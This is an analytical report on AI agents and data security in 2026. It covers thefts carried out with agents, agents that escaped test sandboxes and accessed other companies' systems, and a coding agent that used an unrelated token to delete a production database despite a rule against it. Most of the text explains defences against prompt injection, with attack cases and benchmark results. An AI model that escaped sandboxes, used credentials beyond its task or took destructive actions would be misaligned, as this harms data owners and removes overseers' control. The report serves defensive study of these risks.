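On 13 August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. This is evidence of interest and a reason to expect attempts, but it is not evidence that the tools have been used to steal anything.

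In the thefts reported over the following months, criminals instead used agents to carry out the attacks. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from the security firm Gambit in which agents running Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models attacked companies for about $25 a target. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) attributes more than 100 attacks to one operator, who compromised 27 organisations. At $25 each, 100 attacks would cost $2,500, or less than half a cent for each of the 600,000 stolen records.

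In September, the Spanish data protection agency disclosed the country's first reported breach by an AI agent. Townsend (2026) reports in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that the agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. Muncaster (2026) covers the same case in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*.

Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) reported another theft of Mastercard and Visa details from outside payment platforms in December. Its headline gives 185,000 cards, but its summary refers to hundreds of thousands, so neither figure is very reliable.

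In all of these cases, the attackers used the agents themselves. None of the reports describes a victim's own agent leaking data after reading planted text. A company could have set its own agents' permissions perfectly and still lost its card records this way.

Prompt injection is rare in reports of real thefts, possibly because criminals don't need it yet. A stolen token works reliably, and an agent that searches for ordinary software flaws costs little to run, whereas an injected instruction has to get past a model that may refuse it. Thefts by injection may also be happening without anyone recognising them. The public record can't settle which explanation is right, though the answer matters to a company deciding how much to spend on protection.

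### Agents that left their tests

Some agents have taken data from unrelated companies, apparently without anyone intending it. In October 2026, WorkOS, a seller of infrastructure to software developers, found that someone had copied customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool. A researcher then came forward to say that ARTEX, an AI system for testing security, had left its sandbox during an evaluation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026).

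The agent first gained access on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed on 30 October because of an unusually high number of queries. WorkOS then removed public access to the tool and later listed four security gaps that had let the agent in. The loss was the same as in a deliberate theft, and the researcher's explanation is the only evidence that it was an accident. Criminals have also used ARTEX, so WorkOS couldn't have known from the software alone whether the access was deliberate.

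AI developers have had similar accidents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists disclosures from July and August 2026, including OpenAI's report that two models being tested had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to find the answers. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' live systems, and one case went undetected for months. Meta reported a breach of an outside company during Meta's own testing.

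These cases show that a sandbox failure can harm third parties, but they are poor evidence of how ordinary business agents behave. Several of the models were doing cybersecurity exercises, so breaking into systems was close to their assigned task. An agent that summarises sales leads isn't given that kind of task and usually lacks the tools for it.

### How PocketOS lost its database

The best-known accident with a business agent happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When it encountered a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway,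 the company's hosting provider.

The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it could also delete production data. The agent used it to delete the production database volume. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had records of their bookings.

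Railway's write-up, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, agrees on the central point, that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and the token had access to everything in the account. Railway ran the deletion as it would have for any authenticated program. Its website already allowed users to undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the older interface the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to that interface.

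The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make this choice clear. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted production data. But Railway describes these limits as controlling where a token works, not which actions it allows, and PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

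Crane's post also quotes a "confession" in which the model listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession made the story famous, but it is weak evidence about the cause. A model that has just seen its own deletion command and is asked to explain it will write a plausible explanation, whether or not it is accurate. The command itself is better evidence, because it shows that the agent made the call despite a written rule against destructive actions.

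Many later accounts get the outcome wrong because Crane posted before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered. At that point, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed the recovery. A month later, the security company Cyera still wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) gets the recovery right but wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, when Anthropic only supplied the model.

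### Production mistaken for a test

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 emptied a developer's live Supabase database. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, explains that the agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma needs a disposable database for this comparison and empties it first, but the agent gave Prisma the address of the live one.

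Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews, likes and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the old files Prisma used to rebuild the database didn't include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The site was a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

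Unlike PocketOS, which had never meant to give its agent a production token, this developer granted production access on purpose. In both cases, the agent was working on its assigned task.

Database owners have reported similar losses on public forums. A developer wrote in *Critical Bug Report* that Google's Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, wiped a Supabase database while trying to reset an administrator's password. A Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's built-in agent deleted a database's disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. Each incident is known from a single unconfirmed account, but both accounts come from the people who lost the data.

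Accidents can expose data as well as destroy it, as when AI-assisted code reviews left organisations' internal images in public repositories.

### What Cyera counted

Cyera has tried to count such accidents. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, including entries from incident databases, security news and community threads. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

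The published categories don't add up to either total. The article lists 59 cases of weak access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of "real-world damage":

59 + 22 + 137 = 218.

Some cases may belong to two categories, which would explain why the counts add up to more than 188, but the article doesn't mention any overlap. Later, it gives a different figure for data loss, 18.

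The article is also loose about what it counts. It describes the 188 cases as occurring in corporate production environments, yet its examples include an individual's Windows computer and a private cryptocurrency account. The damage category includes robotaxis that stopped and stranded passengers. Another example is a customer service database at Sears Home Services that was open to the public, an exposure the article itself attributes to misconfigured storage or access controls. The 65 cases of deletion and code destruction are more relevant to readers interested in coding agents that delete databases.

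Because the researchers kept fewer than 5% of the records, small sorting errors could change the result considerably. If they wrongly rejected 1% of the 6,902 records they excluded, they missed about 69 cases, a fifth of the verified total. If they wrongly kept some records, the true count is lower.

Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. It attributes the increase to the spread of coding agents, which is probably part of the explanation. But more users also file more bug reports, and several of Cyera's examples come from Claude Code's public bug tracker. Without knowing how many agents were running, nobody can tell from these numbers whether individual agents became more dangerous.

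Cyera also sells protection against the problem it measured. Its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series that promoted the launch of its product Agent Guardian, two months after the study. This gives the company a reason to prefer broad categories, though it doesn't make the cases false, and many link to public reports that a reader can check. The study is useful as a collection of examples, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often such cases occur.

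### Incidents without harm

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI and labels each event an "incident" if it has caused harm or a "hazard" if it plausibly could. The OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) labels BeyondTrust's demonstration an incident, although the researchers attacked their own account and stole fictional data.

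An AI system writes the monitor's explanations, and those for this entry contradict each other. The monitor assessed five articles about the same finding and labeled three as reports of an incident, one because of a "realized security breach", and the other two as reports of a hazard because no harm had occurred. The hazard labels were correct. The page warns readers not to treat its contents as the OECD's official views, but totals that include the entry don't carry that warning.

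The monitor also classes some general commentary as incidents. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) classes an article about agents and cyberattacks as an incident because the article describes attacks as already happening. Such an article may draw on cases the monitor has already counted. Cyera used OECD trackers as one of its sources, so errors like these can enter other counts unless a reviewer catches them.

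The AI Incident Database, which relies on submitted reports and human editors, handles repetition better because it groups reports of the same event. Many reports of an event may still depend on a single witness. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports of the July 2026 Supabase accident: the developer's Reddit post and two later write-ups. One write-up dates the accident to early August, although Antipov had published an article about it on 30 July.

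### Thefts that nobody notices

Accidents tend to become public because something stops working. Customers complain within hours when an agent deletes a database, but everything keeps working when an agent is tricked into copying one. We would therefore expect to know of more accidents than thefts by prompt injection, even if such thefts were common.

The attacks that became public were also conspicuous. The Nx malware uploaded stolen data to public repositories, the Amazon Q attacker contacted a journalist, and the Cline intruder published a package that anyone could inspect. A patient thief who stole ten sales records a week through an agent would not draw attention in these ways.

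Logs may not reveal a theft, because a misled agent uses its normal login and tools. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem* notes that accidental harm can look "entirely intentional and correct" from a technical standpoint, and the same applies to theft. In the Supabase demonstration, the log would have shown the developer's assistant reading a table and adding a message to a ticket. To recognise a theft, an investigator would have to know what the developer had asked for and which text had made the agent do something else. AgentCore doesn't keep some of the necessary records unless the customer has turned them on.

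A company that finds a theft may keep quiet about it. Halamish and Tokarev expect leaked secrets and bypassed safeguards to be especially underreported, because a company can often replace a password or reverse a change before anyone outside notices. They base this partly on conversations with customers, which outsiders can't check, but the incentive to stay quiet is easy to understand.

Suppose *N* injection thefts occur, a company notices each with probability *d*, traces it to planted text with probability *t*, and publishes it with probability *p*. If each probability applies to the cases that passed the previous step, the expected number of public cases is

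*N* × *d* × *t* × *p*.

The small number of public cases is consistent with these thefts being rare or fairly common, because nobody has measured how often companies notice thefts, trace the ones they notice, or publish the ones they trace. If companies notice 20% of thefts, trace half of those and publish a tenth of the ones they trace, 1% become public, and one known case would correspond to about 100 actual ones. If all three rates are 90%, about 73% become public, and one known case would correspond to one or two.

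## Which protections still work once an agent has been misled?

A company may never notice a theft by prompt injection, so it needs protections that still work when the model has been misled. Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers support tickets by reading the customer's message, looking up the order in the shop's database and posting a reply. An attacker opens an account, buys something cheap and files a ticket telling the agent to find other customers' orders and put their names and addresses in the reply. Assume the model follows these instructions.

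The attacker can write in the ticket that the agent reads and can read the agent's reply, so both conditions for a leak are met. The shop can't remove either one without ending the service, but it can still limit what the agent can fetch, where else the data can go, and which actions the agent can take without human involvement.

### Permissions that follow the customer

A read-only login would stop the agent from deleting orders, but would also stop the agent from posting replies. The shop can instead create a database role that can only read tickets and orders and add replies. A misled agent with this role can't change a price, empty a table or open the payroll records. The equivalent on a hosted platform is to give the agent its own service account.

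Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* describes a similar arrangement for the database in General Analysis's demonstration. A small program checks each query before it runs. In the support role, the agent can use only the two support tables. In an operations role, it can read the secret tokens but not the tables containing customers' messages, so the agent doesn't read an outsider's instructions from those tables while it has access to the secrets. Tansive acknowledges that ordinary database roles could enforce these limits. Those roles are probably safer, because a separate checker has to interpret every query exactly as the database does, and Snowflake's command checker failed at the equivalent task.

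But a role limited to the right tables still exposes the addresses of the shop's other customers, because they are in the orders table that the agent needs. The shop can protect them by running each query as the customer who opened the ticket. The harness takes the customer's identity from the website login and passes it to the database before the model sees the message. Row-level security then returns only that customer's orders, whatever query the model writes. In the notation used for database leaks, everything in *A* is now also in *R*, so the agent can only give the attacker data the attacker can already see.

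This works only if the model cannot change the identity and the agent starts each ticket with no memories of other customers. The agent must also use the customer's identity even when an employee starts it, unlike in the OMNI-LEAK experiments.

The attacker may be someone other than the customer. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out that an order history mixes the platform's own data with text that other people wrote, such as a seller's product description. A malicious seller could therefore mislead the agent while it serves an innocent customer. The agent can then fetch that customer's address, so the shop has to prevent the agent from sending it to the seller.

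### Tokens and network rules

A separate program can add the database login to the model's queries and send them on, without giving the model access to the login. If the agent can also run code, that program should be on another machine or under another account, where the code can't read its files. PromptArmor's script could log in to Snowflake because Cortex Code had stored the developer's tokens where the script could read them.

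If a token leaks anyway, a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it, for example to 15 minutes instead of 90 days. A short lifetime does little to limit damage during the session. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted a production volume in nine seconds. It also doesn't stop an attacker who can get the agent to use its own tools, because the separate program will attach a valid login to any query the model writes.

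Network rules do more against the malicious seller. The support agent only has to contact the shop's database and the model provider, so a firewall outside the agent's machine can block everything else, and the model can't override it. As the AWS sandbox showed, the rules have to cover name lookups and other people's storage buckets as well as web addresses. Researchers got past Salesforce's allowlists through an expired domain in the ForcedLeak attack and through name lookups in SalesBleed. The shop should also display replies as plain text, because an image in a reply could make the customer's browser contact the seller's server.

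These network rules leave the seller, who can't read the agent's reply, with no channel to read from. They do nothing against the customer who filed the hostile ticket, because that customer can read the reply. The shop therefore also needs to run queries under the customer's identity to protect against that kind of attacker.

### What should a person approve?

The shop could have an employee approve every reply. At 1,000 tickets a day and 20 seconds each, this would take more than five and a half hours a day. If one ticket in 5,000 is hostile, the employee approves thousands of harmless replies between attacks. After a few weeks, most people would click approve without reading. Willison (2025) calls this user fatigue in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt had recently fallen for a phishing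 email while jet-lagged.

This is a good argument against requiring approval for everything, but a few actions can still require it. Suppose the shop also lets the agent issue refunds, and 20 a day exceed a set amount. An employee could review each one in two minutes and finish in 40. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes a scheme of this kind, in which reading open data needs no approval, changes within the user's own environment may need a quick confirmation, and irreversible or externally visible actions need a stricter one.

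Applied literally, the strictest approval tier would include every reply, since replies go to outsiders. A leak is also irreversible, so the shop can't exempt replies just because they are routine. But if the shop restricts the agent's queries to the customer's own data, a reply can't reveal anyone else's, and the shop can reasonably require approval only for refunds and changes of address.

Official guidance also favours selective approval. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want people to keep approving high-impact actions, alongside strict privilege controls, isolation and continuous monitoring. TinyFish quotes their advice to put "resilience,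 reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Making actions reversible where possible reduces the number that need approval. For example, if the shop holds each refund for a day before paying it, an employee can still cancel a bad one.

The system also has to tie each approval to the action the user agreed to. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an agent whose user, Alice, approves a reply to an email. If the system records only that the next message may go out, a misled model can send a different message first, containing Alice's private data. That message uses up the approval, so the system blocks the reply Alice wanted.

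The remedy is to approve the exact recipient and text, so that the system blocks anything else. Dongol finds one small leak even then. If the private data happens to match the approved reply, the message goes out one step early, and an attacker who can time the agent's steps learns that the two are identical. The leak hardly matters for a refund, where the employee should approve a particular order, amount and account. The approval screen should take these details from the tool call, not from the model's explanation, which may rely on forged data, as it did in the tests by Choi and colleagues.

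### Logs and decoy records

Supabase advises developers to monitor and log every query sent through its MCP server. For the support agent, a useful log entry would link the ticket's text, the queries that followed, the number of rows returned and the reply. An investigator could then see that a question about one parcel had led to a search for 200 addresses. The log would contain private data, so the agent should be able to add entries but not read them.

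The shop can also plant decoys, such as orders from customers who don't exist. No real ticket concerns these orders, so the database can raise an alarm whenever it returns a decoy to the agent. The alarm still works if the model later encodes or paraphrases the data, because the query triggers it. If the harness holds the reply until this check is complete, the alarm can also stop the leak.

Let a fraction *f* of the orders be decoys. If a thief takes *k* orders at random from a large table, the chance of taking at least one decoy is about

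1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

Decoys are best at catching bulk theft. If 1% of the orders are decoys, a theft of 200 orders sets off the alarm about 87% of the time, and a theft of ten does so about 10% of the time. A thief who wants one particular person's address will probably never touch a decoy. If the shop runs queries with the customer's permissions, the agent should never receive a decoy, so a single alarm would mean that the row-level rules had failed.

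The evidence for decoys comes from tests. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, planted uniquely marked fake credentials in copies of OpenClaw and two related agent platforms. They ran 406 attack tasks and searched for the markers in nine output channels, including replies, outgoing messages, stored memories and logs. Across 15 combinations of platform and model, 20–70% of the attacks succeeded. The tests show that markers can reveal leaks through channels a company might not think to watch. But the researchers knew what to look for and when, so the tests don't show how many real thefts decoys would catch or how many false alarms they would cause.

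In the same tests, a hardened version of OpenClaw cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, but it did so partly by offering fewer features to attack.

### Taking tools away before the agent reads

In the designs described so far, the same model reads the ticket and decides what to do next. A stricter design removes the dangerous tools before the agent reads anything from an outsider and does not restore them during that task. Dongol calls this a fence and used a computer proof checker to prove that it prevents leaks under stated conditions.

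For the proof, Dongol defines a leak by comparing the agent with an imaginary copy that follows the same plan under the same rules but never obeys an outsider's text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the copy wouldn't also reveal. For example, if Alice lets the agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injected order to send the calendar reveals nothing extra. But if an injected order makes the agent include a password reset code, that is a leak, because the copy would never send one.

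Blocking an agent from sending messages protects private data in both of the following cases only if the block takes effect before the agent reads any untrusted text. If the agent reads a hostile email and then a secret while it can still send messages, it can send the secret. Blocking messages after the email but before the secret isn't safe either, because the agent may still hold private data from an earlier session, which it could send before the block takes effect.

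The proof covers agents that follow a plan fixed in advance, and injections that each cause one tool call on a preset schedule. It excludes agents that choose each step as they go, which includes most coding agents.

A fence would remove the support agent's tool for posting replies before the agent opened the ticket. The agent could still draft a reply, but an employee would have to send it. Dongol points out that the definition of security doesn't account for this loss, because the imaginary copy can't reply either. An agent that isn't allowed to do anything also counts as secure, so a company has to measure separately how much work gets done.

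### CaMeL, step by step

An alternative is to keep the tools but hide the ticket from the model that controls them. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using a privileged model that plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model that processes that text without access to tools.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and addressed it in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If someone has tampered with the notes, it may return the attacker's address, and the assistant sends the document there. CaMeL therefore also keeps track of where each value came from. For the support agent, it would work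 like this:

1. The planning model receives the request "Answer ticket 812" and descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It fetches the ticket and labels the text with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and returns an order number in a fixed format. The interpreter labels the number as derived from the ticket.
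4. Before looking up the order, the interpreter checks the shop's policy, which might require that the order belong to the customer who opened the ticket.
5. The quarantined model drafts a reply from the ticket and the order. The draft carries the labels of both.
6. Before posting the draft, the interpreter checks that the customer may read everything that went into it. If not, it blocks the reply or asks an employee.

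The attacker's ticket can still mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return an order number or a draft. If it returns another customer's order number, the policy check in step 4 rejects it. The ticket's instructions never reach the planning model, so they can't add a step to the program.

Willison called CaMeL the first credible mitigation that didn't rely on adding more AI, because an ordinary program makes the security decisions. Supabase tells companies that run their own agents to "strongly consider" CaMeL. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Without a policy for step 4, the interpreter would look up whatever order number the quarantined model returned. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, was "deeply nervous" about asking ordinary users to think about these policies.

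CaMeL also has to write its program before it reads the ticket. If a customer asks about a late parcel and adds that the invoice is wrong, the program may have no step for invoices. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this problem caused most of the task failures in such agents.

### What the 2026 designs gain and lose

Researchers have since tried to keep CaMeL's protection while letting agents complete more tasks. Many of them use AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, chat and travel systems. The figure before each arrow in the table is for the agent without the defence.

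| Design | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.0% | 61.9% → 30.9% |
| Twin Agent | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.1% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| Twin Agent | 60 customer-record and finance tasks, GPT-5.2 | 10.0% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 95.0% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% → 0.3% | 46.7% → 36.7% |
| Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, average of five models | 12.9% → 0.0% | About 25 points lower on a separate test, AssetOpsBench |

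Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran the tests in the first three rows for *Twin Agent*. They allowed CaMeL fewer retries than its developers had, which lowered its task completion rate by about four percentage points. In their own design, one model reads the untrusted text and sends hints of at most 100 or 200 characters to a second model, which acts. A filter checks the hints for injected instructions. Because the hints arrive one step at a time, the second model can change its plan as it receives more information.

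The design assumes that persuading a strong model to misbehave takes a long text. To test this, Hu and colleagues wrote bug reports that made the reading model pass on a prepared hint word for word. The acting model carried out the malicious action in 11 of 232 software repair tasks, or 4.7%. None of the 11 attacks succeeded again in five reruns each, so the defense's failures seem to be partly random. A shop would still be at risk, since an attacker can file many tickets. A length limit also doesn't stop short lies. Another customer's order number fits easily into 100 characters, so the shop would still need to run queries with the requesting customer's permissions.

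With Twin Agent, completion on AgentDojo's chat tasks, the ones most like answering tickets, fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains on other tasks offset this drop in the table's average. On software repair, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent.

ROPE lets one agent read everything but checks sensitive values, such as a payee's account number, before a tool uses them. Depending on the task, the value must appear in the user's request, in an authenticated source that the user named, or in protected fields of the user's own records. A separate model chooses the rules using only the user's request, and an ordinary program enforces them. Ma and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, which often require a change of plan midway.

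ROPE depends on a model choosing the right rule for each task. When Claude Opus 4.8 chose the rules, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.8% for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, which relaxed far more of the default rules. When the researchers prohibited any relaxation, no attack succeeded with any of the four models they tried in this role, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed up For*, found the same dependence on an accurate policy using a very different method. They used diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps, and removed forbidden tools and recipients at each step. No attack succeeded when the policy for the task was accurate, even when the attacker adapted to the defence. Even perfect enforcement can allow a leak if the policy permits the wrong recipient.

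Multi-CaMeL is designed for companies that use several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent its own copy of CaMeL and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents handled the database text safely, but one of them pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the outsider. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately. It completes fewer tasks as a result, but the drop was smaller for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at about 14 points.

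Dividing the work between agents can help even without CaMeL's labels and policies. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a test with 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. When one agent read the untrusted text and another had the tools, two attacks (0.31%) still worked. Limiting the messages between the agents to a fixed format stopped those as well.

The attack rates in the table mostly come from fixed sets of known attacks, many of which strong models already resist. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo without any defence, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't make it immune to attackers who adapt. The designs matter most against attacks that nobody has written yet, which a benchmark can't measure.

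### The options for the support agent

Each protection below assumes that the ticket has already misled the model that reads it.

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow database role | Opening other tables, deleting orders | Every customer's orders | Someone has to work out what the agent needs |
| Queries run as the customer | Fetching other customers' orders | Misuse of this customer's own data | Row-level rules, and no questions that span customers |
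| Short-lived tokens held elsewhere | Theft of a login for later use | Misuse through the agent's own tools | A separate program to hold the tokens |
| Network rules outside the agent | Sending data to outside servers | The reply in the ticket | Keeping the list of destinations up to date |
| Approval of exact refund details | Refunds that no employee has seen | Approval by habit | Staff time and slower refunds |
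| Logs and decoy orders | Bulk theft, if replies wait for the alarm | Theft of a few chosen records | False alarms, and logs that need protection |
| No reply tool once the agent reads | Replies that no employee has seen | Drafts that mislead the employee | An employee has to send every reply |
| Separate planning and reading models | New actions that the ticket asks for | False facts and the wording of the reply | Policies, extra model calls and unfinished tasks |

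Running queries with the customer's own permissions is the most worthwhile protection for ordinary questions about an order. It keeps the data an attacker wants out of the agent's reach, and the agent can still answer on its own. A shop that can't do this, for example because people order without an account, has a much stronger reason to separate the models or have employees send the replies.

### When the task needs private data and the customer's text

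A rule that rejects every value from an outsider's text would also block ordinary requests, such as a customer asking the shop to send a replacement to a new address that appears only in the ticket. ROPE had this problem in one test, when a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill and ROPE refused because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. Of the 96 cases where ROPE blocked a call in an attack-free task and the task then failed, 83 were of this kind.

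Attacks also become easier when an agent relies more on outside text. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended banking agent succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had specified the action and all its details, 23.2% when the agent had to find a detail in outside text, and 66.7% when that text determined the action. The shop can handle the new address by accepting it only from the customer's logged-in account, only for that customer's order, and only after confirmation through the phone number on file.

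Protection is harder when the agent needs information that the customer isn't allowed to see. To decide on a refund, the agent may have to combine the customer's story with a fraud score and the warehouse's internal notes. Queries run with the customer's permissions won't return the score or the notes. If the shop gives the agent wider access, the same model processes the private data and the attacker's text, and its reply goes straight to the attacker. CaMeL's labels would block the reply because it depends on notes that the customer isn't allowed to read. ROPE would let it through because it checks a message's recipient but not its free text. In 21 of the 51 attacks that still succeeded against ROPE, the harm was in the content of a message to a permitted recipient.

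The shop can limit how much private data reaches the reply. A separate process reads the story, the score and the notes, and returns one of eight fixed decisions, such as "refund" or "ask for a photo". The model that writes the reply sees only that decision and the customer's own order. A choice among eight decisions conveys at most 3 bits, so even an attacker who fully controlled the process would need at least 107 tickets to extract a 40-character address (320 bits). Shorter secrets are harder to protect. A fraud score from 0 to 100 takes fewer than 7 bits, so the attacker could extract it with three tickets. Limiting the number of tickets per customer would therefore protect addresses much better than scores.

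This solution gives up some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. The paper's designs also give up flexibility, limiting agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

Some disputes won't fit any of the eight decisions. For those, an employee who knows which private facts the agent saw can read the exact reply before it goes out. The employee would probably notice a stranger's address but might miss a fraud score hidden in the choice of words. If 30 of the shop's 1,000 daily tickets need this review, at two minutes each, it takes an hour a day.
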